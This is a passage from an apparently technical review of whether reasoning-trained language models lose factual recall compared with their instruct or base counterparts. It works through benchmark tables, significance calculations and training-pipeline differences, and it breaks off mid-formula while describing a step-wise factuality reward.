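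Part of that model's deficit may also come from its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But this can't explain all the losses, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B and still scored 17.6 points below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. Yao and colleagues used different questions and a different grader, and also found that this distillation lost accuracy.

The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the small distilled models are less reliable than their instruct counterparts, but they don't give a good estimate of the gap. For QwQ-32B, the below-chance score makes it unclear even whether the model is more or less reliable than its instruct counterpart.

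### An independent test of programming facts

*CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same models on about 1,500 short questions about programming and computer science, roughly half in English and half in Chinese. Human experts checked the answers, which came from technical documentation. The format and three-way grading resemble SimpleQA's.

| Reasoning model | Score | Instruct model | Score | Difference |
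|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.0 | −13.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.3 | −14.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.7 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | −9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32.8 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 36.7 | −3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.0 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 36.7 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 46.7 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 42.3 | +4.4 |

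All four distilled models score below their instruct counterparts, but the losses are proportionally smaller than in the earlier study. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score is 44% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's here, compared with 19% on TruthfulQA and 10% on HalluQA. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the figure is 64%, compared with 33% and 38%. These results add to the doubt about the earlier scores, but they don't prove that those scores were too low, because the subject matter differs.

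The scores are probably not plain accuracy. In one category nearly every model scores a multiple of 25%, which implies four questions, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores 85.7%. No whole number of correct answers out of four gives that percentage. An F-score does, if the model answered three questions correctly and declined the fourth. The F-score combines accuracy with accuracy among attempted questions:

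*F* = 2 × accuracy × accuracy among attempted / (accuracy + accuracy among attempted)

In this example, the F-score is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or 85.7%. A model's F-score is higher than its accuracy if it declines some questions, and equal to its accuracy if it never declines.

A distilled model could therefore have a lower F-score merely because it declines less often, but that can't fully explain the gap in the two smallest pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's F-score of 26.3 requires an accuracy of at least 15.1%, the minimum if it declined every question it would otherwise get wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy can't exceed its F-score of 11.6, so it must have answered fewer questions correctly. By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy is at least 11.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's is at most 6.2%. For the other pairs, differences in abstention could explain some or all of the gap.

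Some of the loss in these two pairs may again come from starting with Qwen2.5-Math models, particularly on questions about databases or web development, which have little to do with mathematics. The 8B Llama and 32B Qwen distillations started from general-purpose models and lost less. The 32B model's 3.9-point deficit is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

A newer distilled model shows a similar loss. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen3 model trained on output from the May 2025 version of R1, scored 30.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 36.8. The comparison is less direct because Qwen3-8B can also reason before it answers.

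### The conflicting results for QwQ-32B

QwQ-32B's 7.3-point lead over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is about twice the margin chance would allow. More frequent abstention could account for some of the lead, since Yang and colleagues reported a combined score. But QwQ-32B also outscored Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 41.0% to 25.3%, on a second independent benchmark, *Encyclo-K* (2025), which builds its questions by combining separate statements of knowledge.

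*Encyclo-K* is weaker evidence about recall, because a model must judge several statements together and may benefit from working through them one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 25.0%, no better than the 32B version. A larger model would normally store more facts, so scores on the benchmark probably depend on more than stored knowledge.

*CodeSimpleQA* tests something closer to ordinary recall, and it gives the more useful comparison for QwQ-32B. On short technical questions, QwQ-32B appears to do better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It could still be more prone to the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but the only study reporting this weakness is hard to rely on because it gives QwQ-32B a score of 29.6% on a test where guessing yields 50%.

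## Which training pipeline lost the most factual accuracy?

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which was trained by RL alone, had the largest reported loss in the comparison by Yao and colleagues. It answered 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for its base model. The distillation-only models also lost accuracy, while the SFT-then-RL models gained a little. The researchers concluded that cold-start SFT followed by RL generally reduces hallucination, while RL or distillation alone increases it.

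The large losses are far too big to be due to chance, but it is much less certain that the pipeline caused them, because the three groups also differ in base models, training data and the kind of counterpart each was compared with.

The study came out in May 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. In November 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp still listed only the preprint.

### Twelve pairs in three groups

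Yao and colleagues took twelve existing reasoning models, sorted them by training pipeline and chose a counterpart for each. The models answered SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions from memory, with three worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

| Pipeline | Reasoning models | Change in accuracy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-then-RL | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, GLM-Z1-9B, GLM-Z1-32B | Higher on both tests in all four pairs | DeepSeek-R1: +4.7 points on SimpleQA, +2.2 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B: 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA. GLM-Z1-32B: 8.4% to 9.0% on SimpleQA |
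| RL-only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DeepMath-Zero, DAPO-Qwen-32B | Lower in five of six results | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero: 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA |
| Distillation-only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Qwen3-14B | Lower on the average of the two tests in all five pairs | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: 35.2% to 25.6% on average |

MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about two thirds of its base model's accuracy on TriviaQA, or roughly 5,400 correct answers out of 17,944 questions.

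R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost more on TriviaQA, the easier test, than its average drop of 9.6 points suggests. Its counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 63.2% on TriviaQA and averaged 35.2% across TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so it must have scored only about 7% on SimpleQA. The distilled model could therefore have lost at most about 7 points on SimpleQA. The average drop amounts to 19.2 points across the two tests, so at least 12 of them must have come from TriviaQA.

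SimpleQA has the same limitation for any small model. A model that starts at 7% can't show a large absolute drop, even if it loses most of its factual knowledge. TriviaQA is more informative for models of this size.

### Which changes are larger than chance?

The standard error measures how much a difference between two scores would typically vary if the researchers drew a new set of similar questions. For two independent results on *n* questions, with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, it is:

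SE = √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*]

Qwen3-32B rose from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, which gives:

SE = √[(0.058 × 0.942 + 0.067 × 0.933) / 4,326] = 0.0052, or 0.52 percentage points

The 0.9-point gain is about 1.7 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers require to treat a difference as more than chance at the usual 95% confidence level.

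The table applies the same calculation to the other results. Where only the size of the change is given, it uses the largest possible standard error, which occurs when both scores are 50%.

| Comparison | Change | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B, SimpleQA | +0.6 points | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, SimpleQA | +0.9 points | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | +2.2 points | At most 0.53 | At least 4.2 |
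| DeepSeek-R1, SimpleQA | +4.7 points | At most 1.08 | At least 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average of both tests | −9.6 points | At most 0.60 | At least 16 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, TriviaQA | −29.9 points | 0.46 | 65 |

DeepSeek-R1's gains are clearly larger than chance would explain, and its SimpleQA gain is close to the 5.2 points that DeepSeek-AI reported. By this calculation, the SimpleQA gains of the two 32B models could be due to chance.

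The calculation is too strict, however, because both members of a pair answered the same questions. A paired test looks only at the questions on which their results differ:

*z* = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

"Gained" counts the questions that only the reasoning model got right, and "lost" counts those that only its counterpart got right. Qwen3-32B answered about 251 SimpleQA questions correctly with thinking off and 290 with thinking on, a net gain of 39. This gain passes the 95% threshold if the model answered at least 73 questions correctly in both modes, which is likely because both modes use the same weights and should have access to many of the same facts.

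GLM-Z1-32B is a harder case because its net gain was only 26 correct answers over its counterpart's total of about 363. The gain would pass the same threshold only if the two models shared about 289 correct answers, or four fifths of the counterpart's total.

Accuracy rose in all four SFT-then-RL pairs, which adds some evidence. If each pair were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen one time in 16. Treating the eight results as independent would overstate the evidence, because a model that gains on one recall test is more likely to gain on another.

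### The same base models score higher elsewhere

These error margins don't cover differences in prompting, sampling or grading, which can be much larger. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team also tested three of the base models on TriviaQA for *MiMo* (2025), its report on the MiMo models.

| Base model | *MiMo* | Yao and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | 60.8% | 45.4% | −15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.5% | −5.5 |
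| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 63.2% | −7.4 |

Xiaomi gave each model five worked examples instead of three and required an exact match with a reference answer. Yao and colleagues accepted any answer with the right meaning, which should have produced higher scores.

Sampling settings may explain part of the shortfall, since the MiMo models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the Qwen2.5 models at 0.7. Base models also tend to keep writing after they have answered. If a response went on to a new question and a different answer, the grader could have marked the whole response wrong. The published results don't test either explanation on these models.

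If the prompts or grading put base models at a disadvantage, the RL-only and distillation-only models probably lost more accuracy than it appears, because nearly all of their counterparts were base models. MiMo-7B-Base's starting accuracy would be about 61%, not 45%. GLM-Z1-32B's counterpart was also a base model, and a small disadvantage for that base model could explain all of GLM-Z1-32B's 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA.

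### Different counterparts for different pipelines

The kind of counterpart is not spread evenly across the pipelines:

| Kind of counterpart | SFT-then-RL | RL-only | Distillation-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Instruct model | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Same weights with thinking off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The instruct model under distillation-only is Llama-3.3-70B, which Yao and colleagues labelled as a base model, probably by mistake.

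The choice of counterpart matters because ordinary instruction training can also change factual accuracy. Suppose a base model answers 60% of a test correctly, its instruct version 52% and its reasoning version 54%. Reasoning training appears to lower accuracy by 6 points when compared with the base model, but to raise it by 2 when compared with the instruct model. If all the models in the study followed this pattern, SFT-then-RL would look better than the other pipelines only because more of its counterparts were instruct models.

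DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1's gain would have been larger if measured against the base model. The distillation losses don't depend on comparing with a base model, because in *CodeSimpleQA* the distilled models also scored below instruct models, although differences in abstention may explain part of that gap. Yao and colleagues reported no comparison between the three RL-only models and an instruct model, so it is unclear how much of the loss ordinary instruction training would also have caused.

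The Qwen3-32B pair raises a separate problem. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining:

1. A cold start on mathematics, code, logic and science problems, with solutions from QwQ-32B.
2. RL on 3,995 problems with answers that a program or reference solution could check.
3. A further round of SFT that taught the model to answer with or without thinking. The examples without thinking included question answering, writing and translation.
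4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

The non-thinking mode was therefore added in the third stage, after the model had learned to reason at length. The 0.9-point gain is evidence that thinking before answering helps Qwen3-32B recall facts, but it is weak evidence about the effect of SFT followed by RL.

Qwen3-32B also scored higher with thinking on in the Qwen team's own tests. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 90.9% with thinking and 85.7% without. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, it scored 73.7% with thinking and 70.9% without. A model can reason its way to the right option in a multiple-choice test, so these gains don't necessarily come from better recall.

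Of the four SFT-then-RL models, only GLM-Z1-32B has a counterpart that Yao and colleagues treat as its starting point. That pair also has the weakest evidence of a gain on SimpleQA.

### Was Qwen3-14B trained by SFT alone?

Yao and colleagues put Qwen3-14B in their SFT-only group. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, SFT was only half of its distillation.

The Qwen team first trained the 14B model to imitate answers from larger Qwen3 models, both with and without thinking. This is ordinary distillation, like DeepSeek-AI's. In the next phase, on-policy distillation, the 14B model wrote its own responses, and the team trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger model, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

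The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Suppose the smaller model is naming the capital of Australia and gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%. With the smaller model's probabilities as *P*, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The smaller model learns from the teacher's probabilities at each point in a response the smaller model wrote, whereas ordinary SFT trains it only on a finished answer.

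On-policy distillation resembles RL in that the model trains on text it wrote itself, but distillation has no reward for a correct final answer and can pass on the teacher's mistakes. Qwen3-14B therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, and its loss of accuracy can't be attributed to SFT alone.

Without Qwen3-14B, the distillation-only group consists of four models that DeepSeek-AI trained on the same set of about 800,000 examples. The models differ in size and base model, so their shared result is unlikely to be due to one base model. It could be due to the training set, however, so it doesn't show that distillation from other reasoning models would have the same effect.

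Developers could easily miss the loss of unaided recall that Yao and colleagues found, because finished models can still score higher than their base models on multiple-choice knowledge tests. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists Qwen3-14B at 88.6% on MMLU-Redux with thinking on, compared with 79.9% for Qwen3-14B-Base. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 88.2% on the same test, and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores 82.0%. The settings for base and finished models may differ.

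### MiMo had already seen long reasoning

The RL-only label also needs qualification for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. Xiaomi did apply RL directly to MiMo-7B-Base, with no cold start, using 130,000 mathematics and programming problems. Rewards followed fixed rules, with partial credit on programming problems for passing some of the test cases.

But *MiMo* also describes unusual pretraining. The second of three stages was about 70% mathematics and code. The third covered about 2 trillion tokens, of which about 10%, or roughly 200 billion, were synthetic answers to mathematics, programming and creative writing tasks. Xiaomi used advanced reasoning models to generate its synthetic reasoning data. By comparison, DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 distillation examples, at an average of 5,400 tokens, total about 4 billion tokens.

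MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost 29.9 points and was not among the better protected RL-only models, even though MiMo-7B-Base had seen far more synthetic problem-solving text before RL than the distilled DeepSeek models saw in their entire fine-tuning. This suggests that exposure to worked reasoning before RL is not enough to protect factual recall, although MiMo's synthetic text was mixed with ordinary documents rather than used in a separate cold start.

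Xiaomi's models also offered a much better test of the pipelines. The company released four versions of MiMo-7B:

- MiMo-7B-Base, after pretraining only;
- an SFT model, trained from the base model on examples that included answers from stronger models;
- MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained from the base model by RL alone;
- MiMo-7B-RL, trained by RL from the SFT model.

Yao and colleagues included only MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and its base model in their accuracy comparison. Running all four MiMo-7B models on TriviaQA would have compared SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL on models with the same size, developer and pretraining. This comparison would have been imperfect, because the SFT examples add new material as well as a new method, but it would have removed most of the differences between the groups.

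### Can the study show that the pipeline is the cause?

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for differences in pretraining text, instruction data or training schedules. They used released models because their academic laboratory could not afford to reproduce RL training at full scale. They call for experiments that hold the training data, number of updates and other settings constant.

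Among these twelve models, those trained with SFT and then RL did better against the counterparts chosen for them. Given these limits, the results don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the SFT-only and RL-only pipelines are "the main causes of hallucination" in reasoning models.

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The group that gained includes a 9-billion-parameter model, while the distillation-only group includes one with 70 billion. Size may still affect how much a model gains or loses, since DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gained more on SimpleQA than either of the 32-billion-parameter models in its group.

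The study's closest test of an added RL stage is its comparison of R1 with its distilled versions, which had the same SFT examples but no RL. R1 gained accuracy, while the distilled versions lost it. RL may have repaired damage from SFT, or SFT may have done less damage to R1 because it is a very large model.

Other experiments make the repair explanation plausible. In a January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues describe work by Jin and colleagues in which SFT reduced performance on unfamiliar kinds of task and RL then recovered part of the loss. RL could not fully restore performance once SFT had fitted the model too closely to its training examples. These findings concern unfamiliar tasks in general, so they don't establish that RL restores recall of names and dates.

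### Lost accuracy and fabrication

Yao and colleagues describe their results in terms of hallucination, but their accuracy figures can't separate false answers from other failures.

On TriviaQA, 84.5% of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's responses were not correct, compared with 54.6% of its base model's. The 84.5% could all be false answers, or could include many refusals and responses with no usable answer.

Some responses ended without an answer. Yao and colleagues give an example in which DeepMath-Zero repeats an invented line from a television series until it runs out of space. Such a response counts against accuracy as much as a false final answer does, even if the model would have answered correctly had it stopped repeating the line. The model also made a false statement in its reasoning, but a user who reads only the final answer would not see it.

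If repetition were as common in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA as in DeepMath-Zero's, it would account for less than half of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's loss in accuracy. The team identified repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers. The same share would amount to about 12.4% of all MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's responses. Even if all of those would have been correct without repetition, the model's accuracy would rise only from 15.5% to 27.9%, compared with 45.4% for the base model. The actual share for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero could be higher, and format failures could also explain some of the loss.

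### How far do the studies disagree?

Hu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues for the view that a complete pipeline can reduce hallucination, and Li and Ng for the view that RL often increases it, even after SFT. Hu and colleagues conclude that evidence increasingly suggests that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that the effect of the complete pipeline is still debated.

The survey presents both sides but doesn't test either. Zijun Yao and Jianhui Chen co-wrote the survey and also worked on the study by Yao and colleagues, so the survey is not a fully independent judgement of it.

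The disagreement is narrower than the opposing conclusions suggest. Both studies tested three of the same reasoning models:

| Reasoning model | Yao and colleagues | Li and Ng |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | More accurate on both tests | More hallucination on all three tests |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Less accurate on average | More hallucination |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Less accurate on average | More hallucination on all three tests |

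The two teams agree that both distilled models did worse than their counterparts, although one team compared them with base models and the other with instruct models. They disagree only about DeepSeek-R1. Both compared it with DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of counterpart can't explain why their results differ.

The kind of question asked can explain the conflicting results. If R1 recalls obscure facts better than DeepSeek-V3 but is more prone to familiar falsehoods, both results are correct, and neither shows whether SFT followed by RL makes a model more factual in general.

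QwQ-32B, the other RL-trained model that Li and Ng tested, also doesn't provide clear evidence against the complete pipeline of SFT followed by RL. It belongs in that group because the Qwen team's March 2025 release post describes RL that started from a cold-start checkpoint, but its HaluEval-QA score was below chance. DeepSeek-R1 therefore provides the main evidence that SFT followed by RL increases hallucination, and also the best statistical evidence that it improves recall.

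## Is the pipeline the cause, or what the model was trained on?

Comparisons between more closely matched models suggest that the pipeline alone doesn't determine whether a reasoning model loses factual accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with RL but no cold start, does as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1. Small models also became more truthful after RL that rewarded true statements. The source of the training text and the choice of reward seem to matter at least as much as the order of SFT and RL.

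### R1's scores at each stage of training

*DeepSeek-R1* lists scores for R1-Zero, the final R1 and three intermediate checkpoints, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. All five were trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they share the same pretraining. The table adds the base model's score from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Model | Latest training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | MMLU-Redux |
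|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 20.1% | – | – |
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 30.3% | 66.4% | 85.6% |
| Dev1 | Cold start on V3-Base | 17.8% | 58.8% | 90.0% |
| Dev2 | First RL stage | 28.2% | 64.2% | 93.0% |
| Dev3 | Second SFT round | 24.9% | 66.9% | 93.1% |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 30.1% | 63.7% | 92.9% |

R1-Zero and Dev1 were each trained directly from V3-Base, so the 12.5-point gap between them on SimpleQA overstates the loss from the cold start. Compared with V3-Base, RL alone raised R1-Zero's score by 10.2 points, and the cold start lowered Dev1's by 2.3. The 2.3-point loss is about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would normally produce, but DeepSeek-AI may have prompted the base model differently from the others.

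Dev1 and Dev2 show the effect of RL most clearly, because Dev2 is Dev1 after the first RL stage and both models reason before answering. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 17.8% for Dev1 to 28.2% for Dev2, a gain of about 450 correct answers. RL on mathematics, code and logic could hardly have taught the model that many obscure facts. Dev1 had probably stored most of them already, but failed to recall them or declined to answer. Dev1 also scored 4.4 points higher than R1-Zero on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, which suggests that the cold start did not erase much knowledge.

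DeepSeek-AI says R1-Zero is limited in open-domain question answering because its RL focused narrowly on reasoning tasks. But R1-Zero did at least as well as R1 on short factual questions.

The second SFT round is harder to judge because accounts differ on which model it started from. The SimpleQA score fell by 3.3 points if DeepSeek-AI continued from Dev2, but rose by 4.8 points if it started again from V3-Base, as the supplement indicates.

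In the second case, Dev3 is in effect a distillation-only model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on the same examples but lost accuracy. Size may explain the difference. The examples may also have suited V3-Base better. A model descended from V3-Base generated most of them, so they probably contain few facts that V3-Base had not stored. Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate a model more than 80 times its size, including answers that relied on facts it may never have learned.

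These scores don't match the ranking by Yao and colleagues, in which SFT-then-RL models gained accuracy and RL-only models lost it. Here the two pipelines scored almost the same, at 30.1% and 30.3%. The results do support part of the ranking, since RL raised the SimpleQA score after both SFT rounds, although the final stage lowered the Chinese SimpleQA score.

The RL-only models that Yao and colleagues tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, so RL alone might harm recall in small models but not in very large ones.

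### SFT and RL on the same mathematics questions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a controlled experiment on a smaller model. They started each time from Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Yao and colleagues used as the counterpart of Qwen3-14B, and trained it in three ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems:

- **SFT with thinking:** the model imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode on.
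- **SFT without thinking:** the model imitated solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off.
- **RL:** the model wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded those with the correct final answer.

For both SFT versions, the team kept only solutions that reached the right answer. It then tested the models on 12 benchmarks, six of which appear below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
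|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | Recognising false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

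Both SFT models improved on MATH-500 but fell below the base model on the other five tests. The RL model improved on all six. Huan and colleagues concluded that RL preserves general abilities and that SFT often causes a model to forget them.

The HaluEval scores are too low to be evidence of lost factual knowledge. HaluEval is the collection from which Li and Ng took HaluEval-QA. If each question also had two possible answers here, the calculation for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B applies again. A score of 2.3% then means that at least 95.4% of the responses contained no usable answer, unless the usable ones were less accurate than guessing.

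The IFEval scores support this explanation. This benchmark checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as using a required format, and both SFT models lost more than 26 points on it. A model that no longer follows format instructions can fail a factual test without having lost any factual knowledge. The SFT model without thinking lost only 1.6 points on MC-TACO but 32.4 on HaluEval, which would be odd if its knowledge had disappeared.

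Of the 12 benchmarks, HeadQA is probably the best measure of factual knowledge. The two SFT models scored 2.8 and 2.6 points below the base model on it, and the RL model scored 2.6 points above. The changes on HaluEval were in the same direction, but for the SFT models they were more than ten times as large. None of the benchmarks is a closed-book recall test like SimpleQA or TriviaQA.

#### The transfer index

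To compare models, Huan and colleagues also calculated a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative change on a group of other tests by the average relative change in mathematics:

*TI* = 100 × (average relative change on the other tests) / (average relative change in mathematics)

A positive index means performance on the other tests improved along with mathematics. On the four non-reasoning tests (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval), the RL model has an index of +29.3, compared with −41.2 for the SFT model with thinking and −250.2 for the SFT model without thinking.

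The size of a negative index is misleading. The SFT model without thinking kept more of its non-reasoning performance than the version with thinking, with an average score of 29.0 compared with 21.1. Its index is much worse only because it gained less in mathematics. Relative to the base model, its non-reasoning scores fell by 45% on average and its mathematics scores rose by 18%, which gives an index of about −2.5 (−45/18). For the version with thinking, non-reasoning scores fell by 65% and mathematics scores rose by 157%.

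The RL model's positive index depends largely on CoQA, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, its index would be about +5. The team also calculated the index for more than 20 released reasoning models and again found better transfer after RL than after SFT. However, those models differ in their data and starting points, as do the models in the study by Yao and colleagues.

#### How far the models moved

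Huan and colleagues then measured how much training had changed the models' next-token probabilities. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for SFT without thinking and 0.084 for RL. On IFEval, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019.

One example is a request for a resignation email to the user's boss. In the RL model's response, 14 of the chosen tokens ranked differently under the base model. The SFT model, which had learned to write as though every request were a difficult mathematics problem, had 158 such tokens, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

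A second measure, how far the average position of a model's internal activations moves during training, fits the team's explanation less well. On the non-reasoning tests, the activations moved almost as far in the RL model (36.9) as in the SFT model with thinking (38.2), but the RL model's average score was 53.2 and the SFT model's was 21.1. The activations moved about three times as far in the SFT model without thinking (113.7), yet it scored higher than the SFT model with thinking.

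Unlike the comparison of released models, the experiment holds the base model and the questions constant. But it varies both the training method and the source of the training text, since the SFT models were trained on text generated by Qwen3-32B and the RL model on its own. The team could have separated the two effects by adding a model trained by SFT on its own correct solutions.

### Distillation on factual questions

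If training on another model's reasoning always reduced factual accuracy, it should do so even when the reasoning is about facts. *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025), which first appeared as *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of distillation on eight instruct models, including six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The team took about 3,500 questions from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of questions that require several linked facts, and asked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to reason through them. It made two training sets:

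- **Plain traces:** 3,434 chains of thought that ended in the correct answer.
- **Graph-guided traces:** 3,886 correct chains of thought for which R1 or QwQ-32B also saw a path through Wikidata, a database of linked facts, from the subject of the question to the answer.

The fine-tuned models received no such paths during testing and had to answer from their parameters.

The paper's main result is a gain of 6 to 14 points in pass@16 for the 32B model with graph-guided traces. Pass@16 is the probability that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, and it can be far higher than the accuracy a user gets from asking once. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pass@16 is an upper bound, because something would have to pick out the correct answer from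 the 16 samples.

Their single-answer results are less favourable. The table shows three of the six tests for the three largest Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Model size | Question only | Asked to think step by step | Plain traces | Graph-guided traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 7B | 37.6% | 38.3% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| CWQ | 14B | 39.2% | 42.2% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| CWQ | 32B | 42.8% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
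| SimpleQA | 7B | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| SimpleQA | 14B | 6.8% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| SimpleQA | 32B | 8.7% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| WebQSP | 7B | 58.0% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 49.2% |
| WebQSP | 14B | 59.9% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| WebQSP | 32B | 62.1% | 61.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

Qwen2.5 models trained on plain traces were more accurate than the original models given only the question in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and test. But the scoring probably put the original models at a disadvantage. The grader checked the final answer inside a box or, if there was none, only the last ten or so tokens. The question-only prompt did not ask for a box, so an instruct model that gave the right name first and then explained it could be marked wrong.

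The step-by-step prompt did ask for a boxed answer, which makes it the fairer baseline. Against it, fine-tuning on plain traces raised accuracy on CWQ for all six Qwen2.5 models. Of the 30 results on the other five tests, 14 were higher, 15 were lower and one was unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore helped on the kind of question used in training, and otherwise did about as well as prompting the original model to think step by step.

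Even this result suggests that distillation doesn't necessarily damage recall. On SimpleQA, plain traces lowered scores by at most 0.9 points relative to the step-by-step prompt. The larger models lost more on WebQSP, about 3 to 5 points. Unfamiliar subject matter can't easily explain those losses, because CWQ's questions are built from a version of WebQSP.

Factual guidance did not make the training examples more useful either. Training on plain traces produced higher single-answer accuracy than training on graph-guided traces in 21 of the 36 combinations, including five of the six on SimpleQA. The graph may have led R1 and QwQ-32B to write confidently about facts the smaller models had not learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge increased hallucination.

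Zhang and colleagues' models differ from DeepSeek-AI's distilled models in more than the subject of their training data, so comparing them can't show that the subject made the difference. DeepSeek-AI trained on several hundred times as many tokens, mostly mathematics and code, and usually started from base models, while Zhang and colleagues started from instruct models. Repeating their experiment with 3,434 mathematics solutions of similar length would test the effect of the subject alone.

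The paper also adds evidence on QwQ-32B, whose results elsewhere conflict. QwQ-32B scored 1 to 4 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the step-by-step prompt on four of the six tests, and within 0.2 points of it on the other two, SimpleQA and WebQSP. These scores are closer to the *CodeSimpleQA* result than to the large losses Li and Ng reported.

### Rewarding true sentences

Li and Ng attributed faulty reasoning steps to final-answer rewards. To correct these steps, they proposed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), a version of GRPO that also checks each sentence of the reasoning.

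A verification model compares each sentence *j* with Wikipedia text about the question and gives it a factuality score *f*<sub>j</sub>: +1 if the text supports the sentence, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. Phrases such as "Wait" fall into the last group. For a response with *N* sentences, the total reward is:

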